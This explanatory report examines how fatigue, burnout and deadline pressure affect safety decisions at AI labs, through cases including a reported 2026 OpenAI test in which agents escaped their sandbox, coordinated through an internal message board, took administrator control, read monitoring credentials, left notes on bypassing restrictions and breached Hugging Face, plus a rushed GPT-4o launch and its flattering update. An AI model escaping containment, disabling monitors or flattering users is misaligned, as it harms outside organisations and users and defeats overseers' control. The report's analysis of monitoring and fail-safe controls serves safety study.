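# Fatigue and individual judgment in high-stakes decisions at AI labs

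## Who makes safety decisions at AI labs, and how long they work

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ thousands of people, but at any given moment only a few decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, whether a worrying test result is real, or whether to halt an experiment that is going wrong. Since 2025, journalists have reported that people at these companies often work 70 to 100 hours a week. How much more dangerous does frontier AI become if the few people making these decisions are exhausted?

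Exhaustion causes harm only if people are tired when they decide, their tiredness impairs the kind of judgment they are using, and no colleague, written rule or automatic cut-off catches the mistake in time. Sleep researchers have studied in the laboratory how tiredness affects judgment, but not at AI companies. Reports of long hours are only indirect evidence of tiredness, and they don't show whether the other two conditions are met. No published study appears to have measured fatigue in anyone making a safety decision at an AI lab.

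### Four kinds of decision

How tired someone can safely be when making a decision depends on how many others share it, how much time they have, and whether anyone can reverse it. Any estimate of how many people are involved is rough, because labs organise themselves differently and some require formal sign-off from several people.

Staff have the least time to decide when an alarm goes off. Labs automatically monitor their computers and the AI systems they test, and somebody has to decide whether each alert is serious. Outside working hours, that is usually the on-call responder, the employee who must answer alarms during a given period. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the labs' models for dangerous abilities, faced such a decision in July 2026 and described what happened a week later in its *Incident Report*. AISI had run one hacking challenge 122 times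 with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving the research systems. It turned out that in 10 of the runs, an agent had acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. The team contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

One or two people may make that first decision in minutes. Letting a test run by mistake can do more harm than stopping it by mistake, because the test can restart in the morning but nobody can undo what an agent has already done to outsiders. The hour in AISI's account also began only at discovery. How long an agent runs uncontrolled before then depends on how soon a person or software notices.

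Judging test results is slower and takes small teams days or weeks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story, describes four experts at AISI spending a Tuesday in May trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax as a weapon. If some of their tricks work, somebody must decide whether the answers would really help an attacker or only repeat what any textbook contains. The team can revise that judgment until someone acts on it, but if they wrongly judge an answer to be safe, the mistake may go unnoticed until someone happens to test again.

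A release decision is a decision to make a model available outside the lab or more widely within it. A handful of senior people usually make it, on the advice of many others, in the days or weeks before a launch date. In April 2026, according to News Times' reprint (2026) of the same story, Anthropic announced a model named Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in the world's networks. A lab can easily reverse a decision to hold a model back, but reversing a release is harder, and how hard depends on the form of the release. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can switch the model off, but it cannot undo what users did in the meantime. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot get them back.

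Labs also write policies that set out which tests a model must pass and which precautions must follow a bad result. Suppose a lab's policy requires outside testing before every release, and its leaders narrow this to major releases. A small leadership group might make that decision over several weeks, perhaps with the board. They could restore the old wording in an afternoon, but any minor releases in between would have skipped the test, and nobody would know what it would have found. Such a change has little urgency, so leaders who are worn out can rest before deciding, unlike an on-call responder.

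### Fatigue, burnout, stress and deadlines

Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform. It has three sources, and a person may suffer from one without the others.

Lost sleep is the obvious source of fatigue. Researchers distinguish acute sleep loss, which is one long period awake, such as a night without sleep, from chronic sleep restriction, which is too little sleep every night for days or weeks. The body clock also causes fatigue, making people less alert in the small hours even if they slept well the day before. Time on task is the third source, because long unbroken work tires people at any hour. In monitoring jobs, this leads to a vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at noticing rare signals as the task goes on.

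People in different roles tire for different reasons. An on-call responder woken by an alarm at four in the morning is working at an hour when the body expects sleep, and has probably slept badly too. A reviewer on the three-hundredth test transcript of the afternoon may have slept well and still miss the one that matters. An executive in the fifth week of a push before a launch is more likely to be chronically short of sleep. Sleep would help the executive, but the reviewer needs a break or a different task, and the responder needs a colleague in another time zone to cover the night.

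Burnout, unlike fatigue, is lasting exhaustion and detachment caused by work, and a night's sleep does not cure it. Recovery may take months away from work or a different job. Stress is the strain people feel when demands seem to exceed what they can handle, and a well-rested person can be under a great deal of it. Deadline pressure is a feature of the schedule rather than a state of the person. Even a well-rested team will leave tests out if it has one week for tests that need three.

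Fatigue, stress, deadline pressure and burnout need different remedies, and a lab can easily apply the wrong one. Sending everyone home to sleep does not help when the launch date leaves no time for testing. Postponing the launch does little for tiredness if the staff fill the extra two weeks with more work. A big release tends to bring fatigue, stress and deadline pressure together, with burnout soon after, so an outsider cannot tell from a bad decision alone which of them caused it.

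### Reported working hours

The Wall Street Journal's *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, October 2025) comes closest to describing the people in charge. It reports that top researchers and executives at Silicon Valley's biggest AI labs regularly work 80 to 100 hours a week. Several of the researchers compared their circumstances to war. A trade-press summary, PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, lists Anthropic, Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI among the companies whose people spoke to the newspaper.

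The BBC followed on 10 August 2026 with interviews of current and former workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. According to TechSpot's account of the interviews, some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic said that major development pushes can last for weeks and take more than 90 hours of work a week. The figure for ordinary weeks came from one former technical employee of OpenAI, who left in 2025 and recalled working at least 70 hours most weeks. The same person described regular "crisis meetings" and going in at weekends to catch up or make sure nothing had broken. Workers at Meta spoke of feeling on call even when they were not working. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered the BBC's questions.

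Amin Shali, a former Google employee, is the only interviewee in TechSpot's account who mentions sleep. Shali said that internal engineering systems began to fail more often after Google moved computing resources to AI projects, and that engineers often had to work through the night to fix them. Shali left in May and has slept better and been healthier since. This first-hand report does not bear directly on model safety, because Shali's work was to keep ordinary systems running.

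Many outlets have retold the BBC's story, which can make the evidence look more extensive than it is, and some of the retellings conflict. TechSpot reports that the former OpenAI employee works 50 to 60 hours a week at a new employer, another AI startup. InternetUA's *Навантаження лише зросло* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Gizmodo article, gives 50 to 60 hours as a normal week at OpenAI itself. TechSpot's version is more specific and probably right. InternetUA adds that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has spoken publicly of working 90-hour weeks. Because he is a named senior leader at a lab, his account is better evidence of decision-makers' hours than accounts from anonymous engineers.

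Long hours are also common outside the frontier labs. In *The Pulse #142*, a newsletter for software engineers, Orosz (2025) described weeks of 80 hours or more as becoming the norm across AI startups. Slashdot's *AI Fails to Deliver a 4-Day Work Week* (2026) quotes the BBC as saying that the United States sets no limit on working hours for anyone over 16, while laws in the UK and Europe cap the week at 48 hours including overtime.

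Nobody systematically asked these people whether they lose sleep during weeks like these. Sleeping eight hours a night takes up 56 of the 168 hours in a week.

| Hours worked per week | Where the figure comes from | Hours left per day after work and eight hours' sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Legal limit in the UK and Europe, in Slashdot | 9.1 |
| 70 | Former OpenAI employee, most weeks, in TechSpot | 6.0 |
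| 90 | Pushes at OpenAI and Anthropic, in TechSpot | 3.1 |
| 100 | Top of the range in Olson and Bobrowsky | 1.7 |

Someone who works 70 hours a week can still sleep properly. At 90 hours, a full night's sleep leaves about three hours a day, seven days a week, for meals, washing, travel and family, so it would be surprising if sleep did not suffer. At 100 hours, a full night's sleep is barely possible. If the higher figures are accurate, it is reasonable to infer some chronic sleep restriction during big pushes. But people estimated these hours from memory, and nobody checked them against a log. People who agree to talk to a reporter about overwork may also work more than their colleagues, or mind it more.

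### Exhaustion among testers and executives

*우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we building a monster?"; 이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, summarises a September 2026 Financial Times report on staff at AISI, which checks the labs' work from outside. According to the report, several AISI employees had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of psychological difficulties. Four people with knowledge of the matter described intense rounds of testing before each new model's release and a technology that was spreading and improving faster than expected.

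AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff, so "several" may be a small share of them and still a serious loss to one team. Leave and counselling suggest burnout or stress more than fatigue, and nothing in the account connects anyone's condition to a missed danger. The account does show deadline pressure, because the labs choose their launch dates and a tester who needs another two weeks can ask for a delay but cannot impose one. The pace can be quick. News Times notes that AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, though testing may well have begun before the announcement, so the six days don't show how long the testers had.

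Some senior people have left their posts, citing their health. IT之家's *AI竞赛背后，从业者健康成为新代价* (2026), a Chinese summary of a July 2026 Business Insider article, collects four cases. Lilian Weng, who co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab after working at OpenAI, stepped down, citing prolonged stress and health problems. Weng reported falling ill more often in the previous seven months than ever before, and told colleagues that keeping up a startup's pace no longer felt possible.

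The other three cases are much weaker evidence of overwork. Fidji Simo, a senior executive at OpenAI, took medical leave and then became a part-time adviser. Simo has postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome, a chronic condition that causes palpitations, dizziness and fainting. Greg Yang, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI, moved to an informal advisory role after a diagnosis of Lyme disease, and described sometimes sleeping 12 hours a day without regaining energy. Tom Siebel, the founder of the business-software company C3.ai, resigned as chief executive in 2025 after an autoimmune disease caused problems with eyesight, and took the job back in May 2026. All three had a diagnosed illness, and none of them blamed working hours in the statements that IT之家 relays, so it would be wrong to attribute their illnesses to the AI race. Weng, Simo and Yang have also left the jobs in question.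 Departures are weak evidence about the condition of the people who still hold such jobs, which is what matters for safety.

One survey, run by Spencer Greenberg's team, comes close to this subject. Greenberg discussed it in July 2026 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the main results. Of 80 respondents, 59% reported burnout and 68% had difficulty switching off from work. 52% said that their psychological difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, and it was more common for people to be under long-running strain but still functioning.

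These figures are high, but the respondents chose to take part, and they included people working on animal welfare and other causes as well as AI safety. The published results don't report separately on people who approve releases or answer alarms at a lab, and they don't cover hours slept or mistakes made. The post also estimates that poor mental health reduces the field's output by 6 to 7%, but its author got that figure by asking an AI model and then skimmed the result. The estimate is a guess about productivity, and productive people can still misread a test.

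One commenter on the post doubted that AI safety work is unusually harmful. The commenter argued that long hours, poor boundaries and competition for status cause much the same distress among young academics, and that it is flattering to think the work's importance explains the suffering. Another replied that AI safety has better funding and more secure jobs than academia, so similar distress in the field needs some further explanation. A third pointed out that many people in AI safety live from one short fellowship to the next. If the strain is mostly the ordinary kind, what hospitals and airlines have learned about tired staff should apply fairly well to the labs.

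A lab could start studying how fatigue affects its own staff with little effort. It could record when each on-call responder last slept and when someone approved each release or dismissed each alarm. Rested colleagues could later review a sample of those decisions without knowing which came at the end of a 90-hour week.

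## The OpenAI alarm of June 2026 that did not stop a test

On Saturday 27 June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI looked into an alarm about a test of the company's models and advised that the test could go on. By 11 July, models in such tests had left their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of what outsiders know about the staff's decisions comes from a technical report OpenAI published in August. The company was writing about its own failure and had good reason to choose its words carefully.

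### Eight weeks of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI switches off some safeguards during the test to find the limit of what a model can do, and it isolates the models from the internet.

In late May, an internal team was the first to notice an agent using an internal service to exchange messages with other agents, and agents reaching the internet when the rules forbade it. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom they told.

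On 27 June, a cybersecurity monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the internal service as a message board and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic knocked the service out late on 4 July. A second alert followed on Sunday 5 July. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline that day, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Within about a day, agents were back on the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

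Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. It took a third alert, on Sunday 19 July, for OpenAI's staff to link the break-in to their own models. They did so on 20 July and stopped the tests. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI had by then been unaware of the breach for a week.

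### What the on-call staff knew

By the end of their investigation on 27 June, the responders knew that the scanning was real and which test it came from. They also knew that agents were communicating and moving around the network in ways nobody had planned. OpenAI has not published their reasons for letting the run continue. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks models to break into software, so a responder who traces a break-in attempt to ExploitGym may conclude that the test is working as intended.

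They apparently did not know how much access the agents had gained. In its later reconstruction, OpenAI found that agents had obtained administrator rights over the service the day before the alarm and had created two administrator accounts. Responders found signs of this on 5 July, but nothing in the report suggests that anyone found them on 27 June.

The responders also had no warnings from OpenAI's automatic monitors, which scan the reasoning a model writes out as it works (its chain of thought) for signs of trouble. The monitors did not run on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the report. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors with this incident in mind.

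Handover, the passing of information and responsibility from one person or shift to the next, also failed. A responder who knew that agents had already reached the internet in May would have had much stronger grounds for stopping the run. On 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board, or at least did not understand what it meant. The May team had seen it nearly six weeks earlier, and the company's on-call staff had found it again only eight days before.

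It is unclear who could have stopped the test. The on-call staff "advised", which implies that somebody else, perhaps the researchers running it, made the final decision. Employees said that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, make most everyday security decisions, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. Nobody has reported that the on-call staff consulted either of them. OpenAI has since promised to specify who may pause a run and who may approve restarting it.

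OpenAI's incident response plan apparently had no rule on which kinds of model behaviour responders must report upwards. The company is now writing one. Its examples of behaviour that should trigger a report include attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The responders had seen signs of both on 27 June, so such a rule would have required them to alert others regardless of their own view of the danger.

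Stopping the run that Saturday might not have prevented the breach. Eight days later OpenAI took the service down on much stronger evidence, and agents still found a new way out soon after the restart. A pause helps only if people use it to work out what is going on. The decision to restart on 7 July therefore looks at least as important as the advice of 27 June, and the people who made it had about two days to think.

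### Why the test continued

Unclear ownership is the best-supported explanation, because OpenAI largely concedes it. OpenAI writes in its blog post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident, and that some of those warnings "should have" led to an earlier response. The technical report, published the same day, uses the milder "could have".

The signal was also odd for a security team, because security responders look for an intruder and on 27 June the trail led back to OpenAI's own test. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It later came to see the incident as misalignment, in which models pursue their goals in ways their makers did not intend.

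But some people at the company already knew of such behaviour. Reuters reported, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, that an agent had earlier left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to bypass internal restrictions. An anonymous employee told TIME that "Models have broken out of sandboxes before" (a sandbox is an isolated test environment). Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. Staff may have let the alarm pass because they had seen too many like it.

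OpenAI was also under pressure to ship. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees say no extra safeguards followed, according to 杨, while an OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes every such concern seriously.

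These emails are good evidence that executives felt deadline pressure, but they don't show that whoever was on call that Saturday felt it. The model that did most of the damage was also a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, although the tests included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it has released. Deadline pressure explains the missing monitors better than it explains the advice to carry on.

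No source says that anyone involved was tired, and the dates of the alerts are almost the only evidence for fatigue. All three came at a weekend, the second on the day after Independence Day. But someone on call at a weekend may be either tired from the week or well rested. OpenAI says the 5 July security incident began at 19:50 UTC, which is 12:50 p.m. in San Francisco and far from the body clock's low point. The report doesn't give a time for the June alarm. Brockman has spoken of working 90-hour weeks, but nobody has linked him to the decision.

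Staff also underrated much the same behaviour in late May, on 27 June and before the restart on 7 July. One exhausted person could explain one of those misjudgments, but explaining all three requires a longer-lasting cause, such as a missing rule or a shared belief that agents in a sandbox can do no harm. A company-wide lack of sleep could also explain them, but there is no evidence of that at OpenAI in those weeks. Tiredness may have made the June decision worse, but the decision can be explained without it.

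OpenAI probably has the records to settle much of this. Its paging log should show when the June alarm went off and how many other alarms the responder had handled that shift, and the rota should show how long they had been on call. Messages from that day might show that a responder asked who could stop the run and got no answer, said that agents do this all the time, or worried about a launch date.

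OpenAI could also run an experiment in which rested responders receive the information that was available on 27 June, with the names changed because everyone in the field now knows the outcome. If most of them also let the test run, fatigue probably made little difference.

So far none of this evidence is public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation. Forlini notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, so the June alarm was outside their scope.

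Employees may be reluctant to fill the gap. Two researchers who had worked on the company's investigation describe their dismissal by OpenAI that autumn in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). They and a third dismissed colleague wrote in an open letter that current staff are afraid to speak up. OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and it has not linked the dismissals to the incident. State investigators may learn more. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

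### The new response rules

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitors on all tests and reinforcement-learning runs (training by trial and error) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When a monitor detects something worrying, the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes.

The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, trigger a page at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is a false positive. When it published the report, the company was also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page within "a short period", which it did not define. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems.

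The 30-minute rule and the automatic termination both rely on a fail-safe default, a rule that activity stops unless someone shows that it may continue. Some trains work this way, braking if the driver lets go of a handle. OpenAI's default in June was the opposite. The test would continue unless somebody made the case for stopping it, so anyone who was unsure, slow or asleep was in effect letting it continue.

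| Rule | If the responder is awake but impaired | If the responder is asleep |
|---|---|---|
| Page at any hour | Reaches the responder, who may misread the alert | Works only if it wakes someone |
| Pause after 30 minutes of doubt | Works if the responder recognises the doubt and acts on it | Fails, because a person has to pause the test |
| Automatic termination (planned) | May not help once the responder has answered | Works |

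Paging several teams at once makes it less likely that everyone sleeps through an alert. Automatic termination would be a backup if everyone did, provided that only a decision about the test could stop the timer. If tapping "acknowledge" is enough to stop it, a responder could do that at four in the morning and fall back asleep while the test continues.

None of the rules deals well with a responder who answers the page, feels sure and is wrong. Something like that happened on 27 June, whether or not anyone was tired. The responders investigated, found a cause and advised carrying on. The new rule, read strictly, would have required them to pause, because the alert was correct and agents were scanning the network. But they could have read it more loosely and called the alert a false positive because the scanning came from a known test. OpenAI can rule out that reading by defining a false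 positive narrowly, so that a correct alert doesn't count as one just because a test triggered it.

The two half-hours could also add up to an hour between detection and pause. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 11 July Hugging Face's live credentials appeared on the agents' message board only 29 minutes after a hostile upload to Hugging Face. The rules can work only if the alarm comes well before that stage.

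An agent may also be able to disable the alarm. The Decoder reports that models had shut down monitoring systems in earlier tests, and Axios reports that the agents read credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. A stricter fail-safe would halt a test whenever its monitor stopped sending signals.

### The price of false alarms

Any rule that stops tests on suspicion will stop some harmless ones, which wastes some computing time and a few hours of staff work. A serious incident causes far greater losses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training on models meant for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It did so partly because of the breach and partly because it was worried about the hacking ability of Astra, its next model.

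If each false alarm at night held up a test for eight hours, until rested staff arrived, 42 such nights would add up to two weeks of delay. Each would delay one test rather than the training of the company's next models. A lab could therefore tolerate many false alarms, though a team with a launch on Friday may still press for a less sensitive monitor.

False alarms at night also wake responders, so a monitor that is wrong twice a week will cause some of the fatigue that the rules have to account for. Responders may also start to expect false alarms and check new alerts less carefully. A lab could avoid much of this by having software pause the test and leaving the investigation until morning. It would then need to wake someone only when an agent might already have reached the outside world.

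## Two rushed or mistaken releases of GPT-4o

AI labs usually have days or weeks to decide on a release, but a fixed launch date can leave very little of that time for testing. OpenAI was much criticised for two releases of GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech and was long the default in ChatGPT. In May 2024 the company launched the model after about a week of safety tests, during which some staff reportedly worked 20 hours a day. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter its users, and withdrew the update within days.

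### The launch of May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its preparedness framework, a protocol for testing models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that some members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. According to the Sun Journal's reprint of the story, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing had begun.

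Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, give a harsher account. One of their sources said that teams had nine days for the safety assessments and worked 20 hours or more a day. The safety teams pleaded with Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request, but this time she said the date could not change. OpenAI had scheduled its event for 13 May to draw attention away from Google's developer conference, which was due on 14 May. The safety team had not finished or verified all its work when the model came out, although its preliminary view was that GPT-4o was safe.

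OpenAI told the Post it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. It also denies that competitors determine its release dates. A representative of the preparedness team said one week was enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed". The representative said the team agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

Both sides therefore accept that the main tests took about a week, but they disagree on whether that was long enough. The evidence for exhaustion is weaker. Kahn and colleagues say several sources confirmed a timeline that the Wall Street Journal had already partly reported, but they attribute the 20-hour days to one anonymous person, who may not have meant that everyone worked such hours on all nine days.

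The party is weaker evidence of recklessness than it sounds. The preparedness representative said company leaders had agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested, so there would have been a launch to celebrate either way. The team also rehearsed for a few weeks and lined up human evaluators in different cities so that testing could start as soon as the model was ready. But the fallback plan depended on someone noticing an alarming result during a very busy week, and on the Safety Advisory Group, an internal board that reviews the results and advises the company's leaders. The team had warned the board that it would have limited time.

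Some of the testing took place outside that week. More than 100 outside testers worked with successive versions of the model from early March to late June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o system card*, its public safety document for the model. Some were therefore still testing after the launch. OpenAI says it initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, which may explain part of the later testing.

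According to a source of Kahn and colleagues, a safety researcher found after the launch that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for persuasion, the ability to change people's minds. OpenAI had rated the model's risk as "medium" and had promised not to release anything rated "high". The company says the later tests had a methodological flaw and that "medium" was correct. It also says that hundreds of millions of people have since used the model safely, but this is poor evidence because users might not notice that a chatbot had persuaded them. If the researcher was right, the team got the rating wrong in the rush, but a lack of time to check results would explain the mistake just as well as a lack of sleep.

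The testers reportedly lost sleep, and they wanted a delay. OpenAI's leaders had set the release date before the 20-hour days began, so the exhaustion was a result of their decision, not a cause of it. Tiredness could still have affected the release if testers overlooked or misread a result and the leaders relied on their assessment. Among the leaders, Kahn and colleagues suggest that the pressure of such launches took a toll on Murati, who left that September. Murati's spokesperson denied that burnout or stress contributed to the departure.

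### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI published its fullest account of the second release, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the update. Sycophancy here means aiming to please the user by flattering them, confirming their doubts, feeding their anger or encouraging impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures. For this update it added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new measure and other changes together weakened the main measure that had been limiting sycophancy.

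The new version then did well in most of OpenAI's checks. Automated tests of its abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users of this version, known inside the company as HH, were also more likely to come back every day. The product team had come to treat daily return as an important measure. OpenAI ran no test for sycophancy before launches, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

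The contrary evidence came from experienced staff, who talk to the model before each launch to get a feel for its behaviour. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check". Some of them said that the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI says this testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If the employees are right, the warning was more specific than OpenAI's post suggests.

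OpenAI says it finally had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update, citing the positive signals from users, and now says that was "the wrong call". Its post does not name the people who approved the release, but they knew about the testers' unease and gave it less weight than the numbers. Managers similarly wanted firmer proof from worried engineers before the Challenger space shuttle launch of 1986.

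OpenAI trusted the test results more than it should have. A model that flatters people tends to score well when the test is whether people like its answers. The same preference for agreeable answers had helped distort the training. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several checks at once. The expert testers were valuable because they judged instead whether the model behaved as OpenAI had said it should.

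OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided the update was a failure. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

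The rollback was quick, but the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding by restoring an older version. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. HH was public for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of the harm, and keeping the March version may have been the more serious mistake.

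OpenAI then changed its review process so that behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, can block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on expert judgment even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an early trial with volunteers. The commercial incentive remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

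### Whether rest would have changed either decision

In 2024, OpenAI's testers could not get enough sleep and still finish their work by the deadline. Someone who works 20 hours a day for nine days puts in 180 hours, compared with 72 hours at eight hours a day. To do the same work by the same date with rested people, OpenAI would have needed two and a half times as many testers. With the same staff, it would have had to drop more than half of the work, though the testers would probably have made fewer mistakes in what remained.

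A good night's sleep would probably not have changed Murati's answer, because Google's conference would still have opened on 14 May. Rest could have changed the outcome if exhausted people missed an alarming test result, since OpenAI had another version ready to launch instead. The persuasion rating is the only known result that might have been alarming, and OpenAI rejects that reading.

There is no sign that the people who approved HH in 2025 were tired, and neither account mentions a deadline for the update. Rested people with the same evidence would probably have approved it too, since the measurements supported a release and the company did not yet treat this kind of bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch. Fatigue can't be ruled out, because tired people may be more inclined to trust a clear number over a colleague's vague doubt. But the rule OpenAI adopted afterwards would have given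 the testers' doubts more weight whether or not the people deciding were tired.

### How long testers get now

After the 2024 launch, OpenAI said it would allow more time for testing in future. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company had instead cut testing time. Eight people cited in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, said staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts the six months of testing for GPT-4, released in 2023, with the days available for the o3 model.

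Some testers had longer. METR, one of the groups that later investigated the Hugging Face breach, said its work on o3 and a smaller model took three weeks. That figure comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of testing periods that labs and testers have made public. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

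| Model | Released | Outside tester | Reported time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

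Testing periods in the table fell sharply after GPT-4 and have often been about a week since then, so they don't show a steady decline since 2024. Many labs and testers publish no figure. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of serious risks. Every testing period in the table is shorter than that, though METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

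A tester with too little time can work longer hours, run fewer tests or decline to give a verdict. Apollo Research, another outside tester, declined to give one on Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop. A lab's own employees would find it much harder to decline with a launch date approaching.

Checking a fix also takes time, and the fix often comes just before launch. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a way around its safeguards against misuse for hacking. OpenAI changed the safeguards and says other outside testers confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

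Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that testers were still complaining in July 2026 of having days where they once had weeks. Many also share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit, so working through the night might not let them run more tests. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, pointed out that labs grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

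Outside testers have gained deeper access in some cases. METR (2026) received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails and could read the model's raw chain of thought, although OpenAI had to approve what METR published. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training as well as just before launch. This could spread the testing over a longer period, but Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that the company named no partner and set no terms of access.

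A fixed minimum period would protect testing time more directly. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes requiring a lab to wait a set number of days before using a new model internally for anything except safety testing. The required wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. It would begin when the lab gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, so the lab could not shorten it to meet a launch date. Testers would then have time to sleep, provided the lab started testing on the first day and spread out the work.

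## The Challenger launch decision and its tired managers

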